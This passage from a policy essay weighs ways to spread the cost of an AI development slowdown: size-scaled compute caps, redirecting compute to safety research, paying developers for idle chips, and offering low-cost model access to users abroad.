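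Suppose one company has a million chips and another has 50,000. A cap of 20 percent leaves them 200,000 and 10,000 for research, so the larger company still has 20 times as many. If the cap is 15 percent for the larger company and 60 percent for the smaller, they have 150,000 and 30,000, and the ratio falls to five. The larger company would have a strong reason to fight the rule, and the smaller would have a reason to avoid growing into the stricter category. Lowering the percentage gradually as companies grow would at least avoid a sudden penalty for crossing a size threshold.

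Redirecting compute is the only one of these schemes that reduces the total cost of the restriction rather than just changing who pays. It makes a false alarm less costly, so officials can also justify acting on weaker evidence. The AI Futures Project would bar companies that redirect compute from training on the data their customers produce. Its proposal to reserve 25 percent of compute for safety would cost them more. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic said about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Companies could meet part of the requirement by donating compute to outside safety groups.

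Compensation suits developers that have no customers to serve. A government could pay them for chips that inspectors confirm are idle and stop paying if they broke the rules, which would add to the penalty for cheating. Paying for lost profits would work less well, because a company could greatly exaggerate the size of the training run it had planned. A developer that is paid generously might lobby to prolong the restriction. Money cannot give patients back lost years, so officials would help them more by using freed chips for medicine. The Institute for Progress gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of such a use.

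Shared access is the most direct way to compensate countries without a frontier industry. American companies could offer hospitals, universities and small firms abroad low-cost access to their existing models. Without such an offer, an American slowdown could send more of these users to Chinese suppliers. About 70 percent of derivative models on Hugging Face already build on Chinese base models, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. But wider access also gives Chinese companies more outputs to copy. American companies would have to host the models themselves and watch for bulk copying, and they would still lose some of their lead through these customers.
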